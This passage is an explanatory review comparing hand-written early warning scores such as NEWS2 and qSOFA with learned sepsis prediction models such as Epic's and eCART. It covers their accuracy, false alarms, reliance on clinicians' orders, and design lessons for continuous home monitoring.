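Accurate ranking also doesn't guarantee that patients do better. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* that many studies have checked the score's predictions but few have tested whether using it improves outcomes. The reviews and randomized trials cited in *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores.

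### NEWS2 and qSOFA on general wards

*Comparison of early warning scores for sepsis early identification and prediction* (Yu, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2021) tests several scores on the records of 45,776 ward patients at a St. Louis hospital, 1,496 of whom developed sepsis. The table gives the results at the time of onset for NEWS2, qSOFA and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), each at its usual threshold. The last two columns convert the percentages into approximate numbers of patients.

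| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Sepsis cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS2, 5 or more | 75.8% | 71.1% | 8.1% | 1,130 | 12,800 |
| MEWS, 4 or more | 47.0% | 88.5% | 12.1% | 700 | 5,100 |
| qSOFA, 2 or more | 33.0% | 95.0% | 18.4% | 490 | 2,200 |

Even with a specificity of 95%, more than four in five qSOFA alarms were false, because only 3.3% of the patients had sepsis. Replacing qSOFA with NEWS2 would find about 640 more patients with sepsis and add about 10,600 false alarms, or roughly 17 for each extra patient found. A hospital might well accept that if each alarm takes a nurse a few minutes, because qSOFA misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, which is a serious failing in a screening tool. V, Varghese and Joseph (2026) write in *Comparison of National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) and Quick Sequential Organ* that doctors no longer favor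 qSOFA for screening because of its limited sensitivity.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact percentages. The researchers kept about 30 patients without sepsis for each one with it, so their sampling largely determined the base rate. If they left out many patients without sepsis, the PPVs on a real ward would be even lower. The records also lacked mental status, and the researchers assumed it was normal, which probably lowered the sensitivity of all three scores.

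The label is also odd in that it required a qSOFA score of at least 2, along with a suspected infection. This should have favored qSOFA, but qSOFA flagged only a third of the cases at onset, presumably because many patients reached the second point only afterwards. NEWS2 had an AUROC of about 0.80 at onset but only about 0.74 six hours earlier. The man in the armchair needs an alarm about ten hours before onset.

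In *Performance of Early Sepsis Screening Tools for Timely Diagnosis and Antibiotic Stewardship*, a study at a Thai hospital, qSOFA had a sensitivity of only 16% and a specificity of 91%. Both were lower than in St. Louis, but its PPV was 66%, which implies that about half of the patients had sepsis. NEWS2 again detected far more cases (68%), but its specificity was only 52%.

### What hand-written triggers do well

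Anyone with the NEWS2 table can work out by hand why an alarm sounded, and can find mistakes before a patient is involved. The College's reviewers compared the cut-offs for NEWS and qSOFA and saw that a patient could score 2 on qSOFA but only 4 on NEWS if their breathing rate is 22–24, their systolic pressure is 91–100 and everything else is normal. They judged this combination very unlikely, and in a check of 60 consecutive patients with signs of infection and a qSOFA of at least 2, all had a NEWS of 5 or more. Sixty patients at one hospital can't rule the gap out, but a critic can tell from the cut-offs exactly which patients to look for.

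A hand-written trigger also needs no training data, which matters for home robots because their makers have few recordings of real emergencies. They could set a limit on breathing rate without them, but would still need real cases to find out how well it worked.

NEWS2's failures are also fairly predictable. It gives the same six points to the same measurements every time, so its designers can list in advance many of the people it will score wrongly. The College's report excludes pregnant women and children under 16, and it warns that spinal cord injuries can make the score either too sensitive or not sensitive enough. A learned detector may behave strangely with an unfamiliar kind of patient, and its developers may struggle to explain why.

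The College has another reason for keeping the rule simple and fixed. Before NEWS, hospitals used different scores, and staff who moved between them could misread a number. The College therefore doesn't let anyone change the cut-offs and still call the result NEWS. This is a strong argument when thousands of people have to pass scores to each other, but a weaker one for a device that calculates the score itself. Software could handle a much longer rule, though people would find it harder to check.

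### Bodies that don't fit the table

A healthy, fit person with a resting pulse of 45 and a systolic pressure of 95 scores three points. The College acknowledges that both values can be normal for some people, but the table cannot account for this. Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025) report in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* that NEWS2 also needs to be more accurate for people over 85, who are among those most likely to use a home alarm. They add that an abnormal value can be part of a healthy response to illness, so correcting it may do harm.

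The need for a second oxygen scale shows how harmful a score can be when it doesn't fit the patient. In some patients with COPD, too much oxygen makes carbon dioxide build up dangerously in the blood, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88–92%. The first version of NEWS had only Scale 1. A patient on oxygen with a saturation of 90%, within that range, scored five: three for the saturation and two for the oxygen. If staff turned up the oxygen until he reached 97%, his score fell to two, even though he was in more danger. On Scale 2, the same patient scores two at 90% and five at 97%.

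Scale 2 solves the problem only if somebody knows which patients need it. The College restricts it to people with a carbon dioxide problem confirmed by a blood test, and requires a qualified clinician to decide to use it. A home device would need that information from a doctor during setup, and an update if the person's condition changed.

Children have their own score. Kirby (2026) reports in *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children* that NHS England is introducing its National Paediatric Early Warning System, which already covers children on wards, in emergency departments from this winter. Separate scoring tables work well for groups as easy to identify as children, but nobody can write one for every person with unusual physiology.

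### No memory

If a man's systolic pressure falls overnight from 180 to 115 while his pulse rises from 55 to 90, he scores zero both before and after, because all four values are in the normal columns. Both changes could matter a great deal, but the trigger uses only the latest values. A nurse looking at the chart might notice the changes, and the College tells staff to follow trends.

The yes-or-no item for oxygen causes a similar problem. A patient gets two points for any amount of extra oxygen, small or large. During the Covid-19 pandemic, patients could therefore get rapidly worse with little change in their score, as long as extra oxygen kept their saturation up. The Royal College of Physicians' *The National Early Warning Score* now tells staff to call a senior decision-maker whenever a Covid-19 patient needs more oxygen, whatever the score. Like Scale 2, this is a patch added after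 people saw the rule fail.

Riccalton and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of modified versions of NEWS2, and in 11 the modified version predicted at least one outcome better. Some versions graded the amount of oxygen, and others added age or trends. One used the highest score from the previous 24 hours and predicted deaths better than the current score did. Designers can write a rule that uses past scores by hand, without a learned detector. But none of the 12 studies tested whether patients fared better, and several covered only people with Covid-19 or other respiratory illnesses.

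### Signs nobody listed

A points score counts only the items on its list. The College considered including pain and urine output but left both out, mainly because pain usually affects the other measurements and staff don't routinely measure urine. NEWS2 also has no item for how a patient looks or feels to the touch.

Sebat and colleagues tested how much this leaves out, using records of 4,581 patients at a Californian hospital whose nurses had called a rapid response team. They combined eight signs that staff can check without equipment. NEWS already covers two of these, altered mental status and the use of oxygen. The other six were:

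- jaundice
- slow return of color to a pressed fingertip
- cold skin
- labored breathing
- dry skin
- ashen, blue or mottled skin

The eight signs predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.704 for NEWS. A simpler check used only mental status, breathing effort, fingertip color and cold skin. Two of the 520 patients with none of these four signs died within a day, compared with 116 of the 857 patients with at least two of these signs.

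The comparison probably makes the bedside signs look better than they are. The researchers tested their model on the same patients they had fitted it to, while they used NEWS unchanged. The patients were also very sick, with 93% already scoring five or more on NEWS, so the result is weak evidence about who needs attention on an ordinary ward. Still, it is quite plausible that cold, mottled skin carries information that the six measurements miss.

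On a ward, people make up for much of this. The College says that a clinician's concern should always override the score. Sebat and colleagues also describe Martha's Rule, which the UK introduced after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns. The rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including relatives, call for an urgent review. The man in the armchair has no nurse to overrule his wristband, but his daughter might notice on the phone that he sounds wrong. His system's designers could make her concern a trigger, whatever his pulse.

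## Learning the trigger from records

People chose the six measurements in NEWS2 and the points for each value. Developers with enough past cases can leave much of this to a computer, which looks for the combination of measurements that best separates patients who deteriorated from those who did not. Some of the resulting models perform better than NEWS2, but others, including the one most widely available in US hospitals, perform worse. This is surprising because a model can use dozens of measurements at once, including blood tests and recent changes, while NEWS2 is a table that nurses add up in their heads.

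### How developers build a learned score

Epic Systems sells the software in which many US hospitals keep their patient records, and it supplies prediction models that run inside it. One of them predicts sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe how Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, prepared version 2 of this model for its own patients:

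1. Epic chose the inputs, which include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments, drugs and procedures.
2. The hospitals took about 250,000 past visits and labeled each by whether the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition.
3. A computer fitted the model to those visits, so that its scores matched the labels as closely as Epic's settings allowed.
4. The finished model calculated a score from 0 to 100 for every adult patient every 15 minutes.
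5. The researchers tried out different thresholds on later visits that were not in the training data.

Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient breathes more than 22 times a minute and, if so, whether his creatinine (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail) is rising. Each path through the questions ends in a number. A single tree predicts badly, so the computer builds many in sequence and fits each new one to the errors that remain:

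F<sub>m</sub>(x) = F<sub>m−1</sub>(x) + η × h<sub>m</sub>(x)

p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−F(x)</sup>)

Here x is the patient's data, h<sub>m</sub> is the newest tree, and η is a small number that limits each tree's contribution. F is the running total, and the second formula turns it into a probability, p. Each new tree is trained to predict y − p, the gap between the label y (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis) and the current probability.

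Suppose that 3% of the training patients had sepsis. Every patient then starts with a total of about −3.5, which corresponds to a probability of 3%. Fast breathing alone might add 0.5, and rising creatinine alone another 0.5. A simple points score would add 1.0 for a patient with both signs, giving a probability of about 8%. But if such patients had sepsis far more often than that, the trees could add 2.0, giving a probability of about 18%. People can write combinations like this by hand, but they have to think of them first. Version 1 of Epic's model could not find them by itself because it used logistic regression, which gives each input a fixed weight and adds up the results, much like NEWS2 with weights chosen by a computer.

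A risk score may not be a probability. At Mass General Brigham, a sepsis model's score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, and the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against specificity was 9. At that threshold, the model flagged about 4,800 of the 5,832 sepsis cases (82%) and raised about 37,000 false alarms in 198,494 visits, so 11.4% of its alarms were correct (the PPV).

### Six scores on the same patients

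Comparing early warning scores tested at different hospitals is risky because the patients and labels differ. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Edelson, Churpek and colleagues avoided this problem by running six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of the stays, the patient died on a ward or went from a ward to intensive care. The researchers tested how well each score predicted such an event within 24 hours.

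They also set each score's moderate threshold to roughly match the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, and its high threshold to roughly match the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Median lead time at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Learned | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Hand-written | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Hand-written | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Learned | 0.828 | 0 hours |
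| Epic Deterioration Index | Learned | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Hand-written | 0.757 | 5 hours |

eCART, a gradient-boosted model, was clearly the best. At the moderate threshold its PPV was 17.3%, compared with 6.3% for Epic's index, so staff would answer about six eCART alarms for each real event and about 16 of Epic's. The comparison with NEWS is even more useful for a hospital that has to decide whether to replace its table. Over whole stays, eCART would have caught 66 fewer deteriorating patients than NEWS at the moderate threshold, while alerting on 41,540 fewer patients. At the high threshold it would have caught 1,473 more and alerted on 4,809 fewer.

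The other two learned scores did no better than NEWS, and Epic's index did worse. The Rothman Index even had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. A buyer therefore can't assume that a score is good because it was learned from records. A learned score can be worse than a table if it uses poor inputs or a poor label, or if its training patients differed from the patients it now monitors.

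Edelson and colleagues recorded a lead time of zero hours for any patient whose score never reached the threshold, so the Rothman Index's median of zero reflects missed patients as well as late alarms. They also measured lead time from the first alarm of the stay, which could have come days before the crisis and had little to do with it. Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so a similar comparison by outsiders would be useful. These limitations don't explain why Epic's index performed worse than a free table of points.

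### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

The problems with Epic's first sepsis model began with how its training data were labeled. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who tested the model, objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss sepsis. A model trained this way learns to predict which patients clinicians will recognize as septic and when they will intervene.

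Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Singh and his colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.63 from a test on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the CDC. They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6, a threshold within Epic's recommended range. The totals they published are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
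|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model would have flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other two-thirds. It would have flagged 6,971 patients in all, or 18% of the hospital's patients. Only 12% of those flagged had sepsis, which is the model's positive predictive value (PPV). Of the 35,903 patients without sepsis, 29,775 would have had no alert, a specificity of 83%, which matches the figure in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

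On the St. Louis wards, qSOFA, a rule with three hand-written items, also had a sensitivity of 33%, but its specificity was 95%. At those rates, it would produce less than a third as many false alarms as Epic's model did. This comparison is rough and can't show that qSOFA is better, because the patients, the label and the timing of the scores were all different. Still, a model that draws on a whole hospital record should clearly beat three bedside checks, and these figures leave it in doubt whether Epic's does.

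Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the Michigan team had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. Hospitals were supposed to tune the threshold before using the model. Epic also said the model was meant to find patients whose sepsis is hard to recognize, and that it would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

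The argument about thresholds is weak. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it could only lower the sensitivity, which was already 33%. The model's AUROC, which covers all thresholds, was a poor 0.63. Epic's point about purpose is better. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped them in a way that it couldn't help the other 660 septic patients it flagged. But staff would have had to deal with 6,971 alerts to find those 183, or about 38 for each. A rapid response team might accept that if each check were quick, but it is probably too many for a ward doctor.

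### Scores that follow the doctor

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then tested whether version 1 was useful before clinicians had acted. They examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and recorded when staff first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test (which doctors use when they suspect sepsis). In about 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the definition of sepsis. They then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

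| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before that point and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the PPV is about the same as the base rate. Clinicians learned little or nothing from an alert at that stage, since a patient picked at random was about as likely to have sepsis.

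A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and the orders go into the patient's record. The model's score then probably rises because past patients with such orders often had sepsis. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that some of the model's data encodes clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The results fit this explanation. Removing only the predictions made after a blood culture order cut the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids, which sepsis patients received less often, cut it only to 0.61.

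Epic's model relies partly on clinicians' suspicion, but that does not explain the whole fall in its AUROC. Early in a stay there is less information of every kind, and sepsis itself may be less advanced. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Very roughly, then, predicting earlier may account for 0.09 of the 0.15 that Epic's model lost, and its dependence on clinicians may account for the rest. The scoring method could also have lowered the final figures, because the researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients whom doctors treated within a few hours had little time to reach a high one.

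On a ward, the absence of an order for a lactate test is weak evidence that a patient is well, because a doctor who had seen him didn't think he needed one. For the man in the armchair at home, it only means that no doctor has looked. A hospital model used in his home without changes would keep counting every missing test as weak evidence that he is well.

Other inputs carry the same information less obviously. Nurses take vital signs more often when they are worried, so the number of readings can predict deterioration even when the readings are normal. Developers of a home system therefore have to remove every input that depends on another person's concern, or at least make sure the system works without it, and then test the system only on the hours before anyone stepped in. The simple model's score of 0.51 suggests that the remaining data may have little predictive value. But that was only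 a basic comparison model, and a wristband that measures pulse all night could supply data that the hospital never had.

### Newer models and other hospitals

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 to address the criticisms of the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, version 2's positive predictive value was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for version 1.

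Version 2 also lost much less performance on predictions made before doctors acted. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUROC barely fell before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. The precision of the alerts rose at the same time, so part of that fall may come from comparing septic patients with a sicker group.

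With these improvements, the criticism that Epic's model merely follows the doctor is much weaker for version 2. But the tests still rely on the Sepsis-3 label, which, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The results show that the model can be ahead of a clinician who eventually notices, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site, but not how it performs when nobody notices, which is the situation a home system is meant for.

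The high AUROCs are also partly due to the choice of patients. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Including them raises the AUROC because someone with a sprained ankle is easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75 rather than 0.89. The 2021 Michigan test covered only admitted patients, so comparing its 0.63 with version 2's 0.92 exaggerates the progress. Wong and colleagues' comparison is fair because both versions scored the same visits.

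An alarm's measured performance depends on what researchers count as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show this with version 2 of a sepsis prediction model on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area. They first scored each visit once, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole visit. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

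They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse experiences, since she has to decide what to do when an alert arrives. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Finally, they simulated a common remedy for alarm fatigue, in which each alert silences further alerts on the same patient for eight hours. An early false alert could then silence a later true one, and the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

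The hourly figures at other hospitals are better. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 for predictions up to eight hours ahead. This may be partly because Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general model, whereas Mass General Brigham had trained its copy on its own patients. The studies also averaged their results differently, so it is hard to say how much the local training contributed.

Evidence on the older tools is now fairly extensive. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the independent tests published up to August 2025. The sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The Deterioration Index had 0.79, almost exactly Epic's figure, so vendors' figures are not always inflated. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support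 tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can adapt to each site. Wong and colleagues found results that support this reply, but they also report that more than 100 health care organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025, compared with 95 on version 2.

Performance varied widely around the average of 0.65. At nine hospitals in one of the studies, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that this version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Those hospitals most need a good alarm. Even with version 2, the threshold score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across Wong and colleagues' sites, so a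 hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few.

Some learned models still rank patients well outside the health system that developed them. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model developed by Duke University's hospitals, on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a separate community health system. Its ranking was excellent, with an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average PPV as the threshold falls to catch more cases, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so most alarms would still be false at many useful thresholds.

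Other models become less accurate when used at a new hospital. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two children's emergency departments where about one visit in 300 involved sepsis. The model did worse there than its vendor had reported, and the researchers attributed this partly to local workflows and documentation habits. A hospital can't tell in advance whether a model will stay accurate, so it has to run the model silently on its own patients first, as Mass General Brigham did, and compare the scores with what happened to them.

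### When to write the trigger and when to learn it

A learned trigger is the better choice when developers have many reliable past cases from the site where the system will run, many measurements per patient, and staff who can test it before it goes live and again later. Large hospitals meet these conditions, and for them the evidence favors a good learned score over NEWS2. The main gain is fewer false alarms while finding about as many patients in danger. The eCART results are strong enough that a hospital with a working data team should at least test such a score against its current table.

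A hand-written trigger makes the most sense where those conditions fail, as they do for a company that makes home robots. The company could train a model on thousands of recorded naps to recognize what is normal, but the model could not learn from them what danger looks like in that room. For the reasons above, the company also could not safely use a hospital model. A short list of limits, written by doctors for the robot's sensors, will miss many emergencies, but the company can tell the family which kinds.

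Small hospitals can use a model trained elsewhere, as Summa Health did with Sepsis Watch, if someone checks it locally. If nobody can, NEWS2 is the safer default. It had nearly the same AUROC as the first version of NEWS at all seven Yale hospitals, and a nurse who doubts an alarm can add up the points herself.

The transparency of a points table matters less to this choice than people sometimes suggest. If a learned score produces 40,000 fewer alerts and finds almost as many patients, most wards should accept being less able to explain each alert. The bigger danger is that opacity hides mistakes in the inputs. Anyone who saw antibiotics listed as a sign of undetected sepsis would have questioned it, because a patient on antibiotics is usually already being treated for a suspected infection.

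### A learned score with hard limits

Designers can also combine the two. The simplest hybrid sounds an alarm if either condition holds:

p(x) ≥ t, or any measurement passes a hard limit

Here p(x) is the learned score and t is its threshold. People set the hard limits by hand at a few extreme values, such as a breathing rate so low that no doctor would want to wait before intervening. The model can add alarms but can't cancel any that the hard limits trigger.

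Suppose that a system monitors 10,000 people for a day, during which 10 emergencies occur. A learned score catches 7 of them and raises 50 false alarms. The hard limits catch 3, including one that the score missed, and raise 6 false alarms, 2 of them for people the score has already flagged. If either the score or a limit can raise an alarm, the system catches 8 emergencies with 54 false alarms. Adding the limits is worthwhile, since it catches one more emergency with only 4 more false alarms. Requiring both conditions would reduce the false alarms to 2 but catch only 2 emergencies.

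The limits are mainly meant to cover cases in which the model has little or no data. Version 2 of Epic's model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, where the share was 30%, a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught only about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so obviously ill that staff treated them at once, but a limit on blood pressure or breathing would work from the first minute without laboratory results.

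A missing score must also look different from a low one. If the wristband loses contact with the man's skin, the software should report that it can't judhis condition, rather than fill in normal values and show a low score. It should do the same for a patient unlike anyone in the training data, although an unfamiliar illness is much harder to detect than a loose strap.

Hard limits add little work only if they are extreme. The Royal College of Physicians found that looser limits, such as the 3-point values in NEWS, can add far more work than detections. Designers can set the limits beyond those values, require a reading to last several minutes, or, as the College did, attach a milder response. For the man in the armchair, the system might call his daughter if his breathing rate stays at 25 breaths a minute for ten minutes, and call an ambulance if it is 8.

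The limits must also be exempt from any silencing. If an alert from the learned score mutes the system for eight hours, and the person's breathing slows to 6 breaths a minute in the second hour, the alarm should still sound.

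## Catching emergencies that develop slowly

A hard limit won't catch a rise in a man's breathing rate from 15 to 20 over an afternoon, because no single reading is alarming, and even 20 scores zero on NEWS2. Slow emergencies also go unnoticed when the patient's body compensates for the damage, when nobody measures him often enough, or when a treatment keeps his readings normal. Lowering the limit is a poor remedy because it adds false alarms, and the reading barely changes until late in the emergency.

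### A young woman who is bleeding

Suppose a healthy 22-year-old falls off her bicycle, tears her spleen and bleeds slowly into her abdomen. Her blood vessels narrow and her heart speeds up, which keeps her blood pressure normal. Trauma courses teach that systolic pressure usually doesn't fall until a healthy adult has lost about 30% of their blood, which for her is more than a liter.

Shortly before that point, she might have a pulse of 108, a systolic pressure of 116 and a breathing rate of 20, with everything else normal. Her NEWS2 score would be 1, because of her pulse, so the chart would allow four to six hours before the next check, and by then her blood pressure may have collapsed.

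A designer can have the system look for the compensation itself. Doctors sometimes use the shock index, the pulse divided by the systolic pressure, which is usually between 0.5 and 0.7 in a healthy adult. Hers is 0.93. Pain, fear and climbing stairs also raise it, so an alarm based on this ratio alone would often be false. The alarm could also miss emergencies in older people who take beta blockers, because these drugs hold the pulse down.

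### Readings hours apart

On most surgical wards, nurses check vital signs every four to six hours. In *Postoperative Hypoxemia Is Common and Persistent* (2015), Sun, Sessler and colleagues recorded the oxygen saturation of 833 patients every minute after surgery and hid the recordings from staff. After smoothing out brief swings, they found that saturation stayed below 90% for at least an hour in 37% of the patients. Nurses missed 214 of 237 such episodes, or 90%.

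The gaps between checks explain only part of this. If a nurse checks every four hours, an hour-long episode has about a one-in-four chance of overlapping with a check, and many episodes lasted much longer. One patient averaged 36 minutes below 90% in every hour of monitoring, yet the lowest of the nurses' 12 readings was 92%. If those readings had been random samples, the chance of all 12 being 90% or higher would have been about 1 in 60,000 (0.4<sup>12</sup>). The nurses' visits must have changed the readings, or the nurses recorded them wrongly.

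Weingarten and Sprung (2022), in *Review of Postoperative Respiratory Depression*, describe a "wake-up effect", in which the patient wakes when the nurse arrives, breathes properly, and dozes off again when the nurse leaves. Sun and colleagues add that some nurses encourage a patient to breathe deeply until the reading improves, then record the better one. Staff can also mistake failing breathing for sleep. In a review of malpractice claims that Weingarten and Sprung cite, the last nursing note before the crisis mentioned sleepiness in 62% of cases. According to *Postoperative Respiratory Impairment Is a Real Risk for Our Patients*, 42% of the breathing emergencies in such claims came within two hours of a nursing check.

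More frequent checks would help less than one might expect, because each check disturbs what it measures. A home robot that wakes a man to ask whether he is all right has this problem, so a sensor he can sleep through is better.

The 37% is probably too high for surgical patients in general. The equipment weighed about 33 kg, and patients who felt well often unplugged it, so many of them had too little data to be included. Nobody had measured saturation before surgery, so some patients may always have had low values at night.

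Blood tests leave even larger gaps in the record, and these gaps matter most when sepsis is just beginning, as in the early cases that Epic's second sepsis model could not score.

### Extra oxygen that hides failing breathing

Opioids can weaken a patient's breathing after surgery, so that carbon dioxide builds up in the blood. On ordinary air, his oxygen saturation falls too, and a clip on his finger detects it. Extra oxygen can keep the saturation normal while his breathing fails. A standard approximation shows why:

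oxygen pressure in the lungs ≈ 713 × F − 1.25 × carbon dioxide pressure

F is the share of oxygen in the gas he inhales, and the pressures are in mmHg. Carbon dioxide pressure is normally about 40, and it roughly doubles to 80 if he moves half as much air through his lungs.

| Gas he inhales | Breathing normally | Breathing half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Air (21% oxygen) | 100 mmHg, saturation about 98% | 50 mmHg, saturation about 80% |
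| 30% oxygen | 164 mmHg, saturation about 99% | 114 mmHg, saturation about 98% |

Raising the oxygen in the air a person breathes from 21% to 30% is enough to stop a fingertip oximeter from showing that their breathing has halved. The NEWS2 early-warning score adds a fixed two points for supplemental oxygen, but those points don't show the drop in breathing either.

The largest study of this problem is PRODIGY, which Khanna, Bergese and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction of Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression on Inpatient Wards*, report. It followed 1,335 ward patients on injected opioids at 16 sites in the United States, Europe and Asia. Monitors continuously recorded their oxygen saturation and the carbon dioxide in their breath, and staff could not see the results. An episode of depressed breathing meant any of the following:

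- five or fewer breaths a minute, for at least three minutes
- a saturation of 85% or less, for at least three minutes
- exhaled carbon dioxide of 15 mmHg or less, or 60 or more, for at least three minutes
- a pause in breathing of more than 30 seconds
- a breathing problem from opioids that staff noticed and had to treat

By this definition, 614 patients (46%) had at least one episode. Medtronic, which makes the monitors, paid for the study. More importantly, nearly all of these patients got through their episodes without a catastrophe. Weingarten and Sprung report that ward staff give naloxone, the drug that reverses opioids, after 3.7 to 53.3 of every 10,000 general anesthetics. Even at the top of that range, an alarm that flagged everyone with a PRODIGY episode would flag about 86 patients for each one who needed naloxone. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two groups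 of patients differ.

In *Incidence of postoperative opioid-induced respiratory depression episodes*, Doufas, Laporta and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of extra oxygen in 202 PRODIGY patients. Pauses in breathing were 2.8 times as frequent while patients received it, but episodes of low saturation were no more frequent, as would be expected if the oxygen were hiding the pauses. The oxygen may also cause some of the pauses, because it weakens the drive to breathe. Staff presumably gave it more often to patients who were already breathing badly, though the result also held among the 88 patients who received it only part of the time.

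Measuring breathing directly would help, but the monitor has to count pauses as well as breaths per minute. Weingarten and Sprung point out that over 99% of episodes in PRODIGY consisted of repeated full or partial pauses between stretches of normal or stronger breathing, and steady, slow breathing was rare. A patient who stops breathing for 20 seconds and then takes several quick breaths can have a normal rate per minute.

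### What continuous monitoring has achieved

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) tested a wrist monitor that works day and night on patients in two surgical wards of a US hospital. All patients wore the monitor. On one ward, nurses could see the readings and received alerts on their phones. On the other, the readings stayed hidden unless they became extreme. The wards swapped arrangements roughly every four weeks for a year, and the analysis covered 798 patients at raised risk of heart trouble.

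| Over the first 48 hours, or the hospital stay | Nurses saw the readings | Readings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Median time below 90% saturation | 70.8 minutes | 103.5 minutes |
| Moved to intensive care | 21 of 404 (5%) | 31 of 394 (8%) |
| Died in hospital | 4 (1%) | 7 (2%) |

Only the difference in low oxygen was statistically significant. Time with low blood pressure or a fast pulse hardly changed. Staff gave extra oxygen to about the same share of patients in both groups, so Khanna and colleagues suspect that the alerts helped by prompting small actions that nobody recorded, such as turning a patient or telling him to breathe deeply. They also cite a Danish trial with 400 patients, in which live alerts cut the time with oxygen saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day.

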